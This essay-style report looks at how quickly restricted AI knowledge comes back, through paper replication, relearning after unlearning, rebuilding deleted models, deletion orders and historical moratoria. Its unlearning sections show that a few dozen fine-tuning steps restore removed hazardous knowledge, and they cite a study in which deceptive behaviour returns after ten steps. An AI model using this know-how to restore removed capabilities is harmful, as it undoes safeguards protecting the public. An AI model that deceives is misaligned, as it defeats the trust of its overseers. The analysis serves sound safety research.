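Replicating published work is easier to test. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers without the original code. The best agent earned 21% of the available marks. On three of the papers, people who held or were studying for doctorates in machine learning earned 41% after 48 hours of work, well ahead of the AI they were compared with. Current models complete far longer tasks than those early-2025 agents, so the agents' scores are a lower limit on what AI can now replicate. The test also covered only machine learning, where the whole experiment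 runs on a computer.

### Where AI helps least

Outside software, some of the original knowledge was never written down. NASA kept the design documents for the F-1, the engine of the Saturn V moon rocket, but engineers who returned to it in 2013 still had to redesign much of it, according to criticalmaas. Workers had built each engine by hand, with quirks that nobody recorded, and some of the standard parts were no longer sold. A model trained on every surviving document would lack information about those quirks, although it might help engineers interpret measurements of an old engine.

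A simple formula shows how far AI can shorten a project. If AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor of k, and the rest takes as long as before, then

new time / old time = (1 − f) + f / k

Los Alamos needed 11 years to make its first accepted plutonium pit. If a quarter of that time was analysis and planning, and AI had made that part ten times faster, the project would still have taken about eight and a half years. Even instant analysis and planning would have saved less than three years. If AI can do 90% of the work in a software project ten times faster, the project would take about a fifth as long. These shares are invented, but the difference between the two kinds of project does not depend on their exact values.

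The estimates in the table should therefore be corrected by different amounts. If a secret is mathematics or code and a well-funded rival wants it, a half-life of months is now a better guess than one of years, though the evidence is a handful of cases from a single autumn. The recent AI lags already include any help developers got from their own models, so shortening them again would count that help twice. For pits, engines and other hardware, the old figures are still the best available.

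## How quickly does knowledge return to a model that was made to unlearn it?

Anyone with a model's weights can usually restore unlearned knowledge with a few dozen steps of further training, each on one batch of text. For a model with 7 billion parameters, a step takes about six seconds on two high-end chips, so recovery takes minutes. By comparison, others needed four to six months to match o1 and GPT-2. Knowledge returns more slowly if the developer left the relevant text out of the training data, but they have to decide to do that before training.

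### Three ways to make a model forget

Ordinary training lowers a model's error, which measures how badly it predicts the next word of its training text. Gradient ascent reverses this process, raising the error with each step on the text that the developer wants the model to forget. This can also harm the model's predictions on other text, so many methods add a second goal of keeping the error low on everything else.

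Other methods scramble the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that it computes at each layer between input and output. The best known is RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, give the objective of a close relative of RMU, which in simplified notation is

L = a × average of ‖h(x) − (h₀(x) + c·u)‖² over texts x to forget

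  + b × average of ‖h(y) − h₀(y)‖² over texts y to keep

Here h is the representation in the model being trained, and h₀ is the representation in an untouched copy. The vector u is a random direction the developer fixes in advance, c sets how far to push, and a and b weight the two goals. Training minimizes L. The first line is smallest when the representation of every text to forget has moved a set distance in the random direction. The second is smallest when the model processes all other text exactly as before.

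Applying this method to Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters, cut its score on WMDP from 54.4% to 25.6%. WMDP is a public multiple-choice test that uses its questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and guessing would score 25%. Zephyr's score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.4% to 55.9%. Dang and colleagues describe the random push as noise that obscures the model's access to the knowledge, which would leave the knowledge itself in place.

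A third approach is to train a fresh model on the outputs of an unlearned one. The fresh model copies the unlearned model's behaviour but not its weights, so anything still hidden in those weights should mostly not be passed on. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) credits Lee and colleagues (2025) with showing that such a model can match one trained only on harmless text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that the evidence comes from small models, with at most 500 million parameters. The approach also requires a second training run, which is expensive for a large model.

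### Hidden knowledge and removed knowledge

An unlearned model that fails a test may have lost the knowledge or may still hold it in a form that no longer affects its answers, and its score would be the same in either case.

Researchers can look for hidden knowledge by examining a model's representations directly. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained a small model to recite one sentence and then applied five unlearning methods to it. With each method, a simple classifier reading the model's representations still recognised the sentence with 100% accuracy. The classifier also scored 92.2% on a model distilled from a teacher that had never memorised the sentence, but that score may be due to chance, because the threshold for chance in their similar tests was 92.9%.

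Recognising a sentence is also different from reciting it. When Rupa and Andy erased the signal their classifier relied on from one layer of another model, that model still recited its memorised text. A trace that a classifier can detect may therefore not be enough to bring the knowledge back.

In a relearning test, the tester trains the unlearned model a little on the forgotten material and measures how quickly its score rises. Such training would teach the material to any model, so the tester also needs to give the same training to a control model that never had the knowledge. If the unlearned model improves much faster than the control, it had kept some of the knowledge.

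Another check is to train the model on some facts and test it on others. Deeb and Roger did early work of this kind in 2024, and *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) cites them for the finding that training on similar facts can bring back forgotten ones. If a fact returns that was neither in the new training text nor inferable from it, the model must still have had it after unlearning.

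Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, tested relearning with biographies of invented authors, which no model could have seen elsewhere. They scored how much of the forgotten text a model could reproduce, from 0 to 1. After unlearning with RMU, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 0.054, about the same as the 0.064 of a control that had never trained on the forgotten authors. After further training on a mixture of forgotten and retained biographies, the control reached 0.082 and the RMU model reached 0.755. Almost all of the RMU model's gain must have come from knowledge that RMU had hidden.

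The choice of training text made a large difference. When Chen and colleagues trained the RMU model on only the retained biographies, it reached 0.123, a rise about a tenth as large as on the mixture. A smaller model, with 1 billion parameters, rose from 0.105 to 0.412 on the retained biographies, about half of its rise to 0.742 on the mixture. Indirect material therefore recovers much less than the mixture, but a developer cannot count on the amount being small. Oddly, the forgotten biographies alone did only slightly better than the retained ones, reaching 0.139 in the larger model and 0.420 in the smaller.

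### How far the scores recover

In *Where, What, and How to Forget*, Das and Roy (2026) tested recovery in three open-weight models, using 100 training examples and up to 100 steps. The largest, Qwen3-8B, originally scored 64.8% on the biology part of WMDP. Unlearning by gradient ascent cut this to 38.9%. Within 25 steps of relearning, the score had risen to 61.0%, recovering 85% of the loss, and after 100 steps it was 64.5%.

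Das and Roy's own method first finds the parts of the network that the knowledge most depends on and changes only those. It cut the score to 37.8%. Relearning raised the score to 44.5% after 25 steps, recovering a quarter of the loss, and to 58.4% after 100 steps, recovering three quarters. The score was still rising when the test ended. The other two models, from Google and Microsoft, followed the same pattern.

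After unlearning, the accuracy of a classifier reading the middle layers of Das and Roy's model had dropped to 31.5%, close to chance. Yet the model regained most of its lost score within 100 steps. Either the classifier missed some remaining knowledge, or the model learned the material again, or both. Without a control model that never had the knowledge, it is impossible to tell how much each contributed.

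Das and Roy used a single learning rate, which is the size of the adjustment in each step. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that the learning rate can determine whether a method appears to work. They treated versions of Llama-3.1-8B with nine existing methods and counted the steps each version needed to pass 60% on the biology test at five learning rates. At the lowest rate, seven of the nine were still below 60% after 510 steps. One of them, TAR, which was designed to resist tampering, rose only from 29.0% to 30.7%. At each of the three highest rates, all nine passed 60%, after an average of 20 to 90 steps depending on the method and rate.

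The threshold was higher than the original Llama model's score of 48.2% in the same set-up. A treated model had to do better than the original to pass, so some of its improvement probably came from practice at the test. The original needed 10 to 20 steps to pass at the three highest rates, so the treatments added only about 3 to 70 steps.

| Treatment | Model and test | Original score | Score after treatment | Score after relearning | Training | Source |
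|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Qwen3-8B, biology | 64.8% | 38.9% | 61.0% | 25 steps | Das and Roy |
| Gradient ascent | Qwen3-8B, biology | 64.8% | 38.9% | 64.5% | 100 steps | Das and Roy |
| Das and Roy's method | Qwen3-8B, biology | 64.8% | 37.8% | 44.5% | 25 steps | Das and Roy |
| Das and Roy's method | Qwen3-8B, biology | 64.8% | 37.8% | 58.4% | 100 steps | Das and Roy |
| RMU | Llama-3.1-8B, biology | 48.2% | 25.9% | Over 60% | 23–40 steps, except at the lowest rate | Rosati and colleagues |
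| TAR | Llama-3.1-8B, biology | 48.2% | 29.0% | Over 60% | 66–126 steps, except at the lowest rate | Rosati and colleagues |
| RMU | Qwen2.5-14B, cybersecurity | 58.3% | 47.9% | 55.2% | Only text that it was meant to retain | Chen and colleagues |

Rosati and colleagues also proposed their own defence, which rescales some of the weights without changing the model's answers, so that any training step large enough to teach the model something wrecks it instead. At strong enough settings, the model broke down at every learning rate they tried. But they proved that a skilled attacker can undo any defence of this kind by enlarging the model, and that the work required grows only in proportion to the model's size. They did not consider attackers with the resources to distil the model or train a new one.

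Unlearned behaviours can return as easily as unlearned facts. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) cut the rate of deceptive answers in two models from over 50% to under 3%, but ten steps of training on deceptive examples could restore most of the deception.

### Robust models that are only damaged

A method can score well on forgetting, or on resistance to relearning, because it has damaged the whole model. In Das and Roy's experiments, gradient ascent badly damaged Qwen3-8B, lowering its MMLU score from 67.4% to 56.8%, while their own method lowered it to 64.9%. Gradient ascent also raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 8.4 to 14.9, making it much worse at predicting ordinary prose.

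In the smaller model that Chen and colleagues tested, gradient ascent cut a combined score for general usefulness to 0.199, compared with 0.596 for the control. The model could no longer reproduce much of the forgotten text or do much else. Training on the retained biographies brought its usefulness back to 0.598 and raised its score on the forgotten text from 0.086 to 0.284. Part of the apparent forgetting had been general damage, which the training repaired.

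Chen and colleagues' own method deletes weights that matter more for the forgotten text than for the rest. It lowered a 14-billion-parameter model's cybersecurity score from 58.3% to 42.9%. Training on retained text did not restore the knowledge, and the score slipped to 41.7%, whereas the same model treated with RMU regained 70% of what it had lost. The deletions also lowered the MMLU score from 78.8% to 66.8%, while RMU lowered it by less than a point, so some of the resistance may come from the model being weaker. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. In their experiments with biographies, a milder setting preserved more usefulness but let more of the forgotten text return.

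Earlier researchers had suggested judging robustness by how far unlearning moves the weights from their original values. Chen and colleagues showed that distance alone is a poor guide, because adding random noise ruins the model but moves the weights far enough to score as highly robust.

Damage can also be confined to subjects close to the target. Ataee and Triantafillou compared 12 unlearning methods on up to four models and found that methods with similar forgetting scores had changed the models in very different ways. Some had hardly changed the model, while others had changed related subjects at least as much as the target or had altered how the model handled all text. On Llama-3.1-8B, RMU multiplied perplexity by roughly 10,000 on the text to forget and by roughly 100 on related text that the model was supposed to keep. Perplexity on general text did not change, so a test of general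 ability would miss the damage to the related text.

### Leaving the material out

A developer can avoid the problem of hidden knowledge by never training the model on the material. To test this with text related to biological threats, O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, some on the full data and some on data with the relevant documents filtered out. Their stronger filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage, many of them harmless, because the researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little. Even the more elaborate version of the filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. They found no loss of general ability in the models trained on filtered data.

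They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by training them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models substantially resisted relearning through 10,000 steps, which took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. Earlier defences had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Training on Wikipedia text left the filtered models' scores unchanged, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles representations much as RMU does.

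Rosati and colleagues got a less encouraging result from one of these filtered models. Its score on the biology test rose from 40.8% to over 60% after 126 steps at the highest learning rate, but reached only 47.6% after 510 steps at the next rate down. Differences between the tests may explain part of the disagreement. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer would score 46% on the full test, so they removed questions that a model could answer without reading them. A model can therefore gain many points on the full test by learning patterns in the answer choices. Still, resistance over 10,000 steps with one training text and one learning rate does not guarantee resistance in general.

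Filtered models also answered questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Models with circuit breaking did not, so combining the two methods protected against more kinds of attack. No combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied such a passage. O'Brien and colleagues also tried training on deliberately false information about the subject, which gave no clear improvement over filtering alone.

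Filtering whole documents can also leave knowledge behind in stray sentences. GPT-2, for example, learned basic French from the little French quoted in some of its English training pages. Rathi and Radford therefore removed individual tokens instead of documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

After filtering by token, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Filtering by document caused only about a 30-fold slowdown by the same measure. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. The slowdown from token filtering grew with model size, which is encouraging for using the method on much larger models.

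The figure of 7,000 is less certain. Rathi and Radford report that their models spanned about two orders of magnitude in compute, while 7,000 is almost four, so the figure depends on extending a trend line well below the smallest model they trained. More importantly, it measures how weak the filtered model is at medicine, not how hard it would be to train it in the subject. They also report that filtering withstood hostile fine-tuning ten times better than a leading unlearning method, and this smaller factor is the relevant one for anyone releasing a model's weights.

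Rathi and Radford found that models trained on token-filtered data learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. For medicine, this is evidence against some people's worry that a model has to know about a subject to recognise questions it should refuse.

Localised training is a compromise between filtering and unlearning. In gradient routing, proposed by Cloud and colleagues in 2024 and developed by Shilov and colleagues in 2025, the developer trains the model on all the data but tries to direct the chosen knowledge into a separate part of the network, which can then be removed. Rathi and Radford think the main advantage is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. Once part of the network begins to specialise in a subject, it may also absorb unlabelled examples of that subject. A filter would let those examples through, and the whole model would learn from them.

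### Resistance as a share of training from scratch

Steps are a poor unit for comparing defences because the batches of text can differ in size. A better measure is

resistance = compute needed to restore the knowledge / compute needed to train the model from scratch

Compute is again roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. N is the same for relearning and original training, so the ratio of their compute is roughly the number of relearning tokens divided by the number of original training tokens.

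For the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues, the resistance is 305 million tokens divided by 550 billion, or about 0.055%. The true resistance is higher if the models still lacked the knowledge after those 305 million tokens. For an unlearned Llama-3.1-8B, suppose each step uses about 30,000 tokens, as theirs did. Forty steps then use 1.2 million tokens. Meta trained the original model on about 15 trillion tokens, so the resistance is about 0.000008%, or one part in 12 million.

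These shares are tiny partly because training from scratch also teaches a model grammar, arithmetic and everything else. A fairer way to measure how much an unlearning method removed is to compare the training needed to restore the knowledge with the training needed to teach it to a model that never had it. Rosati and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison. At the highest learning rate, the nine treated models needed 20 to 66 steps to pass 60%, while the filtered model, which had never been trained on the material, needed 126. The treated models therefore needed between 16% and 52% as many steps as the filtered model.

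That range could be wrong in either direction. The filtered model was trained on far less text than Llama, so it probably learned more slowly, which makes unlearning look worse than it is. But it also started from a higher score, which makes unlearning look better. A proper comparison would use two versions of the same model, one trained on filtered data and one unlearned, and let the attacker choose the best settings for each. Das and Roy compare their method with "full retraining" of Qwen3-8B, which they say takes about 18.5 hours on a single chip. Nobody could train such a model from scratch in that time, so the figure can't serve as the denominator.

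Even filtering has so far been shown to withstand only an inexpensive attack. If a high-end chip rents for $3 an hour, the whole attack by O'Brien and colleagues on their filtered models cost about $100. An attacker would also need relevant text and some skill at training models, which may be a bigger obstacle than the computing bill. Restoring dangerous skills, as opposed to facts on a multiple-choice test, could cost much more, but none of these experiments measured that.

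If another developer releases an equally good open-weight model without removing the knowledge, an attacker can use that model instead of restoring what was removed from the first. Unlearning or filtering an open-weight model therefore protects the public only while that model is better than the alternatives, and in recent years that lead has often lasted a few months.

### When the developer keeps the weights

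Relearning requires access to the weights or to a service that adjusts them. If the developer allows neither, unlearning only has to withstand users' prompts, and any knowledge still hidden in the model does much less harm. The developer can also screen questions and answers and, when somebody finds a weakness, fix it for all users at once.

Unlearning has an advantage over filtering when a user pastes dangerous information into the prompt. A model with circuit breaking fails to use the information, whereas a filtered model uses it readily. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this weakness of filtering could also be useful, because a developer could give trusted researchers a filtered model connected to a database of the missing material and deny everyone else access to the database.

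Fine-tuning services are the main gap in the protection that unlearning gives closed models. Many companies let customers fine-tune these models on their own data, and a customer can restore unlearned knowledge by accident. RMU lost most of its effect on the 14-billion-parameter model when Chen and colleagues trained the model on text that the unlearning had not targeted. A developer that sells fine-tuning should therefore repeat its safety tests on each customer's version.

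The protection also depends on the weights staying secret. Someone who steals them, like someone who downloads an open-weight model, would need only minutes of training to undo most of the unlearning methods tested so far. The developer can reverse the unlearning even more easily, by loading a copy of the model saved beforehand.

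## If a model is deleted, how long would it take to rebuild?

A developer that deletes a model and every saved copy has to train it again. Rebuilding a large model from early 2025 would take about ten weeks if the developer had lost only the weights, and up to about eight months if it had also lost its data and experimental results. Older models take far less time. By March 2026, a single rented machine could train a model as good as GPT-2 in under two hours.

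### What deletion leaves behind

A developer that deletes a model's weights still has its code, data, staff and computers, and usually has logs of which settings worked and which experiments failed. Other people may have saved the model's outputs, which they can use for distillation.

Some copies of the weights are easy to overlook. Training programs save the unfinished model at intervals in case of a crash. If a copy saved 90% of the way through training survives, the developer has to repeat only the last 10%. Backups and versions adapted for particular customers may survive too.

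### Adding up the rebuild time

Staff can collect data while they run experiments, so for a developer that has computers,

rebuild time ≈ longer of (data, experiments) + main training run + later training

DeepSeek has published unusually full figures for the last two parts. The main training run for the model underlying R1 took about eight weeks on 2,048 chips, and the later reasoning training took less than two weeks on 512. Repeating both would take about ten weeks. The leading American companies seldom publish such figures, and their newest models may take longer.

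Repeating the experiments could take longer than the training itself. For both GPT-3 and OPT-175B, work other than the final run accounted for roughly three quarters of the computing cost, about three times as much as the run itself. If the same was true of DeepSeek, repeating every experiment on the same chips would take 24 weeks. This is an upper limit, because staff would remember many of the lessons and could look up others in published papers.

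Losing the code would matter less. Based on Cottier's estimates for GPT-3, it would delay an experienced team by about two weeks and an inexperienced one by two months.

How long it would take to replace lost data depends on the kind of data. Anyone can download large collections of web text, but a developer would have to recreate private material, such as answers written by experts and the practice environments in which models learn long tasks. In the table, recreating this material is assumed to take three months.

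| Lost along with the weights | Extra time | Total | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 10 weeks | DeepSeek's figures |
| Training code | 2 weeks | 12 weeks | Cottier's estimate for Meta |
| Training code and experienced staff | 2 months | 19 weeks | Cottier's estimate for EleutherAI |
| Private training data | 3 months | 23 weeks | Assumption |
| All results of experiments | Up to 24 weeks | Up to 34 weeks | Cost shares for GPT-3 and OPT-175B |
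| Private data and all results of experiments | Up to 24 weeks | Up to 34 weeks | Staff can replace both at once |
| Computers | Weeks if rented, often over a year if built | Three months to well over a year | Assumption |

The upper figure of 34 weeks (eight months) is plausible because outsiders without the original developer's private material usually needed four to eight months to match a withheld result. A developer that had lost everything could also save time by downloading an open-weight model, probably about five months behind the frontier, and training it further.

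The main run also gets shorter as methods improve. If compute requirements keep halving every eight months, rebuilding a two-year-old model takes an eighth of the original compute, so repeating DeepSeek's eight-week run after two years would take one week on the same chips.

None of these figures includes the time between the end of training and release, which was 218 days for GPT-4. A developer would have to repeat at least some of its safety tests on a rebuilt model, because it would not behave exactly like the original.

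### Retraining GPT-2

GPT-2 is the best-documented example of an old model becoming cheap to rebuild. Karpathy estimates in *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* that training the original model in 2019 cost about $43,000, for a week on 32 of Google's AI chips. Gokaslan and Cohen reported a similar cost, $50,000, for their copy the same year.

In July 2024 Karpathy trained a model the size of GPT-2 in 24 hours for $672, on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips, according to Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024). In his later project, nanochat, a model succeeds if it beats GPT-2's combined score on 22 benchmarks, even if its design differs. nanochat's *Leaderboard* records the fastest runs, and RepoPilot, a service that summarises software projects, lists an even faster one from 14 March 2026.

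| Date | Training time | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 168 hours | $43,000 | Karpathy |
| July 2024 | 24 hours | $672 | Best of AI |
| October 2025 | 12 hours | $288 | Willison |
| January 2026 | 3.04 hours | $73 | Willison |
| 4 March 2026 | 2.02 hours | $48 | nanochat |
| 14 March 2026 | 1.65 hours | $40 | RepoPilot |

The October 2025 and 14 March costs assume the project's usual price of $24 an hour for the machine. By January 2026 the cost had fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. Karpathy attributes the drop to better chips, software, algorithms and data.

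Chips explain little of the recent fall, since every run from 2024 onwards used the same kind of machine. Switching to a better public text collection, for example, cut the time from 2.76 hours to 2.02, and an AI agent working by itself then found changes that cut it to 1.80. Part of the fall since 2024 may be because the 2024 run was rough. Karpathy had not fully tuned it or thoroughly tested the result.

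The $40 figure covers one successful run by someone who already knows what to do. It excludes the many earlier trials and even the time spent on evaluation during the run. A company that had lost GPT-2 in 2019 and wanted it back within a month would have had to pay roughly the 2019 price.

These are training costs. They are separate from the price of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score, which can fall for reasons that don't speed up a rebuild, such as a smaller profit margin for the company that sells access.

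### Equal ability in a different model

Retraining produces a model with similar abilities, but not an identical one, because developers normally start from random weights and small differences in the order of calculations can grow during training. Nanochat records scores between 0.251 and 0.268 for seven models that Karpathy trained with the same command. Four beat GPT-2's score of 0.257, and the other three fell just short. All seven also differed from GPT-2 in design and training text, so they would answer many questions differently.

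IAPP's *Explaining model disgorgement* warns that a retrained model may not work in place of the old one, because each retraining can produce different behaviour. This difference hardly matters to anyone who fears a capability, but it matters more to a business that has built a product around one model.

Losing a particular model can matter to users. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Although GPT-5 was better on most benchmarks, many users complained that they missed the older model's warmth, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. It could do this only because it had kept the weights. Somebody with enough saved conversations could train another model to imitate GPT-4o's tone, but it would not be the same model.

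Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. A retired model whose weights are preserved is suppressed rather than lost, and its developer can bring it back as soon as computers are available to run it.

### When regulators order deletion

Since 2019, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has ordered companies to delete models. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) traces the practice to the case of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data. The FTC ordered it to destroy any algorithms that came "in whole or in part" from the data. The company had closed in 2018, so it had no reason to rebuild anything.

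The clearest evidence on rebuilding comes from Everalbum, a photo storage company that had trained face recognition models on its customers' photos. The FTC found that it had misled customers about this and, in a settlement announced in January 2021, gave it 90 days to delete the models. The company, by then called Paravision, confirmed in a report a year later that it had done so, according to Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024).

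Paravision had replaced the models about four months before the settlement. It announced on 31 July 2020 that it would close the photo service, and in September it released a new model that it told reporters used none of the customers' photos (Biometric Update's *FTC declares facial recognition surveillance tech dangerous*). In *Why we are closing the Ever photo storage service*, the company promised that its accuracy would not suffer. Both claims are the company's own. It may also have started work on the new model long before July, so the dates don't show how long the rebuild took.

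Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that the order made Everalbum "forfeit the fruits of its deception". Everalbum lost the models and the photos but kept its engineers and whatever they had learned from building the old system.

In other cases there was less to rebuild, or the company was barred from using a replacement. The FTC settled with the weight-loss company WW and its children's app Kurbo in 2022. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) notes that nobody had accused Kurbo of training an algorithm on the children's data. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used a face recognition system that wrongly identified customers as criminals. The FTC ordered it to delete the system's photos and any models derived from them, and banned it from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. The ban limited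 Rite Aid far more than the deletion did, because a shop can buy a new system without training anything.

The FTC issued similar orders against the camera maker Ring, the education company Edmodo and the software company Avast. Ring had to delete its models only where this was technically feasible. In a 2023 case over children's voice recordings, the agency let Amazon keep the models it had already trained and restricted only the company's future use of the recordings.

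Deletion can also come so late that it does the company little harm. The dating site OkCupid gave three million users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014. After the FTC settled with OkCupid in March 2026, Clarifai certified that it had deleted the photos, and then told a member of Congress that it had also deleted the models trained on them. Clarifai still sells face recognition, and Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) notes that it did not answer questions about how many models there were or how long it had used them.

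### Demands to delete much larger models

All these models were probably small compared with a leading language model. In its copyright suit against OpenAI, the New York Times has asked for the destruction of every GPT model trained on its articles. When Wilf-Townsend wrote in 2025, no court had ruled on this kind of remedy.

Copyright cases since then have treated AI models differently. In a $1.5 billion settlement with authors, Anthropic promised to delete pirated books and its copies of them within 30 days of a final judgment, as Andrews reported in *What the proposed Anthropic copyright settlement could mean for AI data deletion*. The promise did not cover the Claude models. In July 2026, in a case against the AI music company Suno, a Munich court held that a model that has memorised songs is itself an infringing copy, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI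 copyright win in Germany* (2026). The judgment was not final.

Wilf-Townsend objects that the FTC's usual wording is disproportionate because it requires a model to be deleted even if the unlawful data made up a tiny part of its training and contributed nothing to its value. The size of the penalty also depends on the model's age. A company forced to delete its newest model could lose ten weeks of sales and, if its rivals were five months behind, about half its lead. It would lose very little by deleting a model several years old.

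Retraining without the unlawful data at least produces a model that doesn't contain it. That may be enough for a deletion order meant to protect privacy or copyright, even if the new model is just as capable. But an order meant to remove a dangerous capability fails if the developer builds an equally capable replacement.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

A deletion order works only if the recipient controls every copy of the model. A downloaded model is an ordinary file that runs without a connection to its developer, so the developer cannot switch it off and often does not know who has it. Users also compress, modify and rename models, which makes the copies hard to find.

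Even very high compliance would not be enough. Suppose 1,000 people have a copy, and each independently has a 99% chance of obeying a request to delete it. The chance that every copy disappears is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about one in 23,000. A single remaining copy is enough to supply everyone else again.

In August 2024, the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image model, from the Hugging Face website. Other users uploaded a copy to the same site, and people kept downloading it.

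Governments have more power than companies to withdraw a model, but they too would struggle to delete every copy. In September 2026, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a European Commission spokesman said the Commission could, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The Commission could make the developer of a closed model stop serving European customers, but the weights would still exist. It could also press websites to take down an open-weight model, which would make the file harder for new users to find but leave existing users' copies in place.

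## How long do moratoria hold, and what do they gain?

A moratorium is an agreement or order to stop an activity for a time. If people stop before a capability exists, nobody has to recall copies of it later, but everyone who could do the work has to refrain from doing it. The best-known moratoria have lasted from seven months to more than thirty years.

### Moratoria in biology

In July 1974 a committee of American biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. The pause was voluntary, and as far as anyone knows, everybody observed it. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, California, and agreed on precautions under which most of the work could restart. The US National Institutes of Health turned these into guidelines in June 1976. Biologists used the time to decide which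 experiments needed which precautions, and to breed weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. The delay did the field little lasting harm, since by 1978 scientists had used recombinant DNA to make human insulin.

In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in some experiments on bird flu. The pause lasted a year, while governments reviewed the work and set conditions for it. In October 2014 the US government suspended its funding for a wider group of experiments, on flu and two other viruses. This stopped 21 projects at first, though officials later let about half of them resume. In December 2017 the government replaced the suspension, which had never applied to work without federal funding, with case-by-case review.

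In 2015 scientists called for restraint in heritable genome editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in ways the child can pass on. An international summit that December declared it irresponsible to go ahead until the safety questions had answers and society broadly agreed, but the summit had no power to enforce this. In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Several American scientists had heard about his plan beforehand, but none made it public. A Chinese court later sent him to prison for three years, which probably deterred imitators more than the summit had.

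Restraint has lasted much longer for human reproductive cloning. Scottish researchers announced the cloned sheep Dolly in February 1997. Within weeks, the US government barred federal funding for cloning people, and many countries later banned it outright. Almost thirty years on, nobody has produced a verified human clone, although researchers in China cloned monkeys in 2018. But few people want a cloned child, and most attempts to clone animals fail, so there has been little pressure to break the bans.

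### Nuclear testing

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated a treaty. France did not join them, and it tested its first bomb in 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and carried out more than 50 tests by the end of the year, including the largest explosion anyone has ever set off. Design work had continued during the moratorium, so Soviet designers presumably had a backlog to test.

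In August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons and invited the United States to follow. The Americans kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. It stopped again in October 1991, and this time Congress responded a year later with a nine-month moratorium on American tests, which successive presidents kept in place. The moratorium had lasted 33 years when President Trump said in October 2025 that he had ordered new tests. His energy secretary explained that they would not involve nuclear explosions.

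| Moratorium | Who had to stop | How long it held | How it ended | Work done meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments, 1974 | Biologists everywhere, voluntarily | 7 months, or 2 years to the US guidelines | Safety rules replaced it | Safety rules, weakened bacteria |
| Bird flu experiments, 2012 | Leading researchers, voluntarily | 1 year | Researchers lifted it | Government reviews |
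| Flu and two other viruses, 2014 | Projects with US federal funding | 3 years | Case-by-case review replaced it | Study of risks and benefits |
| Heritable genome editing, 2015 | Nobody formally | 3 years | Births in China | Reports and debate |
| Human cloning, 1997 | Whoever national laws or funding rules covered | Nearly 30 years (censored) | No verified breach | National bans |
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | Three countries | Almost 3 years | Soviet Union resumed | Treaty talks, new designs |
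| Soviet nuclear tests, 1985 | One country | 18 months | Soviet Union resumed | Appeals to the United States |
| American nuclear tests, 1992 | One country | 33 years by late 2025 (censored) | – | Computer simulation, monitoring network |

A moratorium's planned length is evidently a poor guide to how long it will last. The 60-day moratorium on bird flu research lasted a year, and the nine-month moratorium on American nuclear tests has lasted decades.

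### Why some lasted

A moratorium is harder to keep when many people could break it. Suppose 300 laboratories are able to edit an embryo, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so in any given year. The chance that all of them hold back for three years is

0.999⁹⁰⁰ ≈ 41%

Only a few countries can test a nuclear weapon, and other countries' instruments can detect the explosion, whereas nobody outside He Jiankui's circle could have detected his experiment.

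*Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) examines what would keep a country from rebuilding nuclear weapons after giving them up. Ritchie accepts that a country determined enough could probably rebuild them, so the aim can only be to reduce its capacity and desire to try. He borrows a distinction between weak and strong decline. In weak decline, production has stopped but the materials, skills and organisations remain, so restarting is fairly easy. In strong decline, these have fallen apart, and the country would have to reassemble them from what is left.

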